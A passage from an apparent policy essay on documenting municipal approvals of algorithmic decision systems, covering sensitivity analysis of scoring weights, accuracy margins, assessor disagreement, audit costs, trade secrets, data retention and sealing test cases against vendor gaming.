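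| Override | The housing director approved the system but ordered a human check of every refusal for six months, because the margin was small |
| Outcome after six months | 90 errors in a random sample of 1,000 of the system's recommendations |

The entry on other weights comes from a sensitivity analysis, the test of alternative choices that the OECD handbook recommends. A city could try a few sets of weights, but then it might pick only those that confirm its decision. It is better to find the point at which the decision changes. If the weights of accuracy, speed and privacy are a, s and p, and add up to 1, then:

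score − 0.70 = (0.70a + 0.80s + 0.65p) − 0.70 = 0.10s − 0.05p

The system passes whenever the weight of speed, s, is at least half the weight of privacy, p. The weight of accuracy makes no difference, because the accuracy value happens to equal the threshold. An objection that the city undervalues privacy therefore changes the decision only if privacy should count more than twice as much as speed. The analysis varies the weights but not the two limits, because the city may not trade those limits away.

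The decision is more sensitive to the accuracy test. With 2,000 cases, a result of 94% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. At 93% the score would be 0.695, and the city would have refused the system. The privacy scores are also close to the floor, and one of the three assessors put the system below it. A record that gave only "0.72, approved" would omit both the margin of error and the assessors' disagreement.

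The last row is the most important. An error rate of 9% means 91% accuracy, which lowers the score to 0.645 if the other values stay the same. The drop is too large to attribute to the sample, so the city should reopen the approval. The sample has to include people the system recommended for aid as well as those it rejected, because people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal.

Cryptographic commitments would help with the privacy row. Before the three assessors talk, each could submit a hash of their score combined with a random number. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had changed a score afterwards to make the assessors look more consistent.

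### What the record costs

If one privacy assessment takes 20 hours, two extra assessors add 40 hours per system. A city that reviews 40 systems a year would need another 1,600 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. It could cut this to 600 hours by using the extra assessors only for the ten closest cases and five others chosen at random. Without the random cases, the city wouldn't learn how often a single assessor is badly wrong about a system that looks safe.

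People are also more likely to fill in long forms without thinking, or to skip them. New York's staff had a workbook for checking bias audits and didn't use it. Having an outside reviewer occasionally rescore a few files, as the Comptroller's auditors did, would probably improve the records more than making the form longer.

Vendors will object that the record exposes trade secrets, and some of it might. But the city's weights, its limits and its reasons for an override are not the vendor's trade secrets. The city can follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and show the rest to a regulator or court without publishing it. It can also run an outsider's test on its own computers and release only the totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists. New York's employers have a harder problem. Most rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's code or training data, so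 they would have to secure that access in the contract.

The evidence may include applicants' files, which privacy law discourages keeping for long. The city could keep the scores, reasons and versions for as long as it uses the system and several years after, but delete or anonymise the personal files sooner. It could then no longer rerun the accuracy test exactly, so it should let an auditor repeat the test before removing the files.

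Requiring publication can also lead organisations to hide bad results, as New York's law seems to have done. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would stop employers from overwriting old ones. A city could also require auditors to file every completed audit directly with the regulator, and require employers who claim the law doesn't apply to them to file a short statement explaining why. The regulator would then know how many audits should exist.

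The strongest argument for secrecy is that people game rules they can see, as local officials did with Colombia's poverty score. But Canada's visa applicants tried to guess criteria they couldn't see, and Das and colleagues warn that such guessing may lead people to misrepresent their circumstances. Secrecy is also harder on applicants with unusual circumstances, who can't learn from similar applicants as others can.

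How much to publish depends on how easily someone can fake an indicator. A vendor that knows the city measures days to human review can improve its score only by arranging faster reviews or by falsifying a log that an auditor can check, but a vendor that has the accuracy test cases can train its system to pass them. The city could therefore publish its indicators, weights and limits in full, but keep the test cases sealed and publish only a fingerprint of them. After each round, it could open the test cases for inspection and write new ones for the next round.
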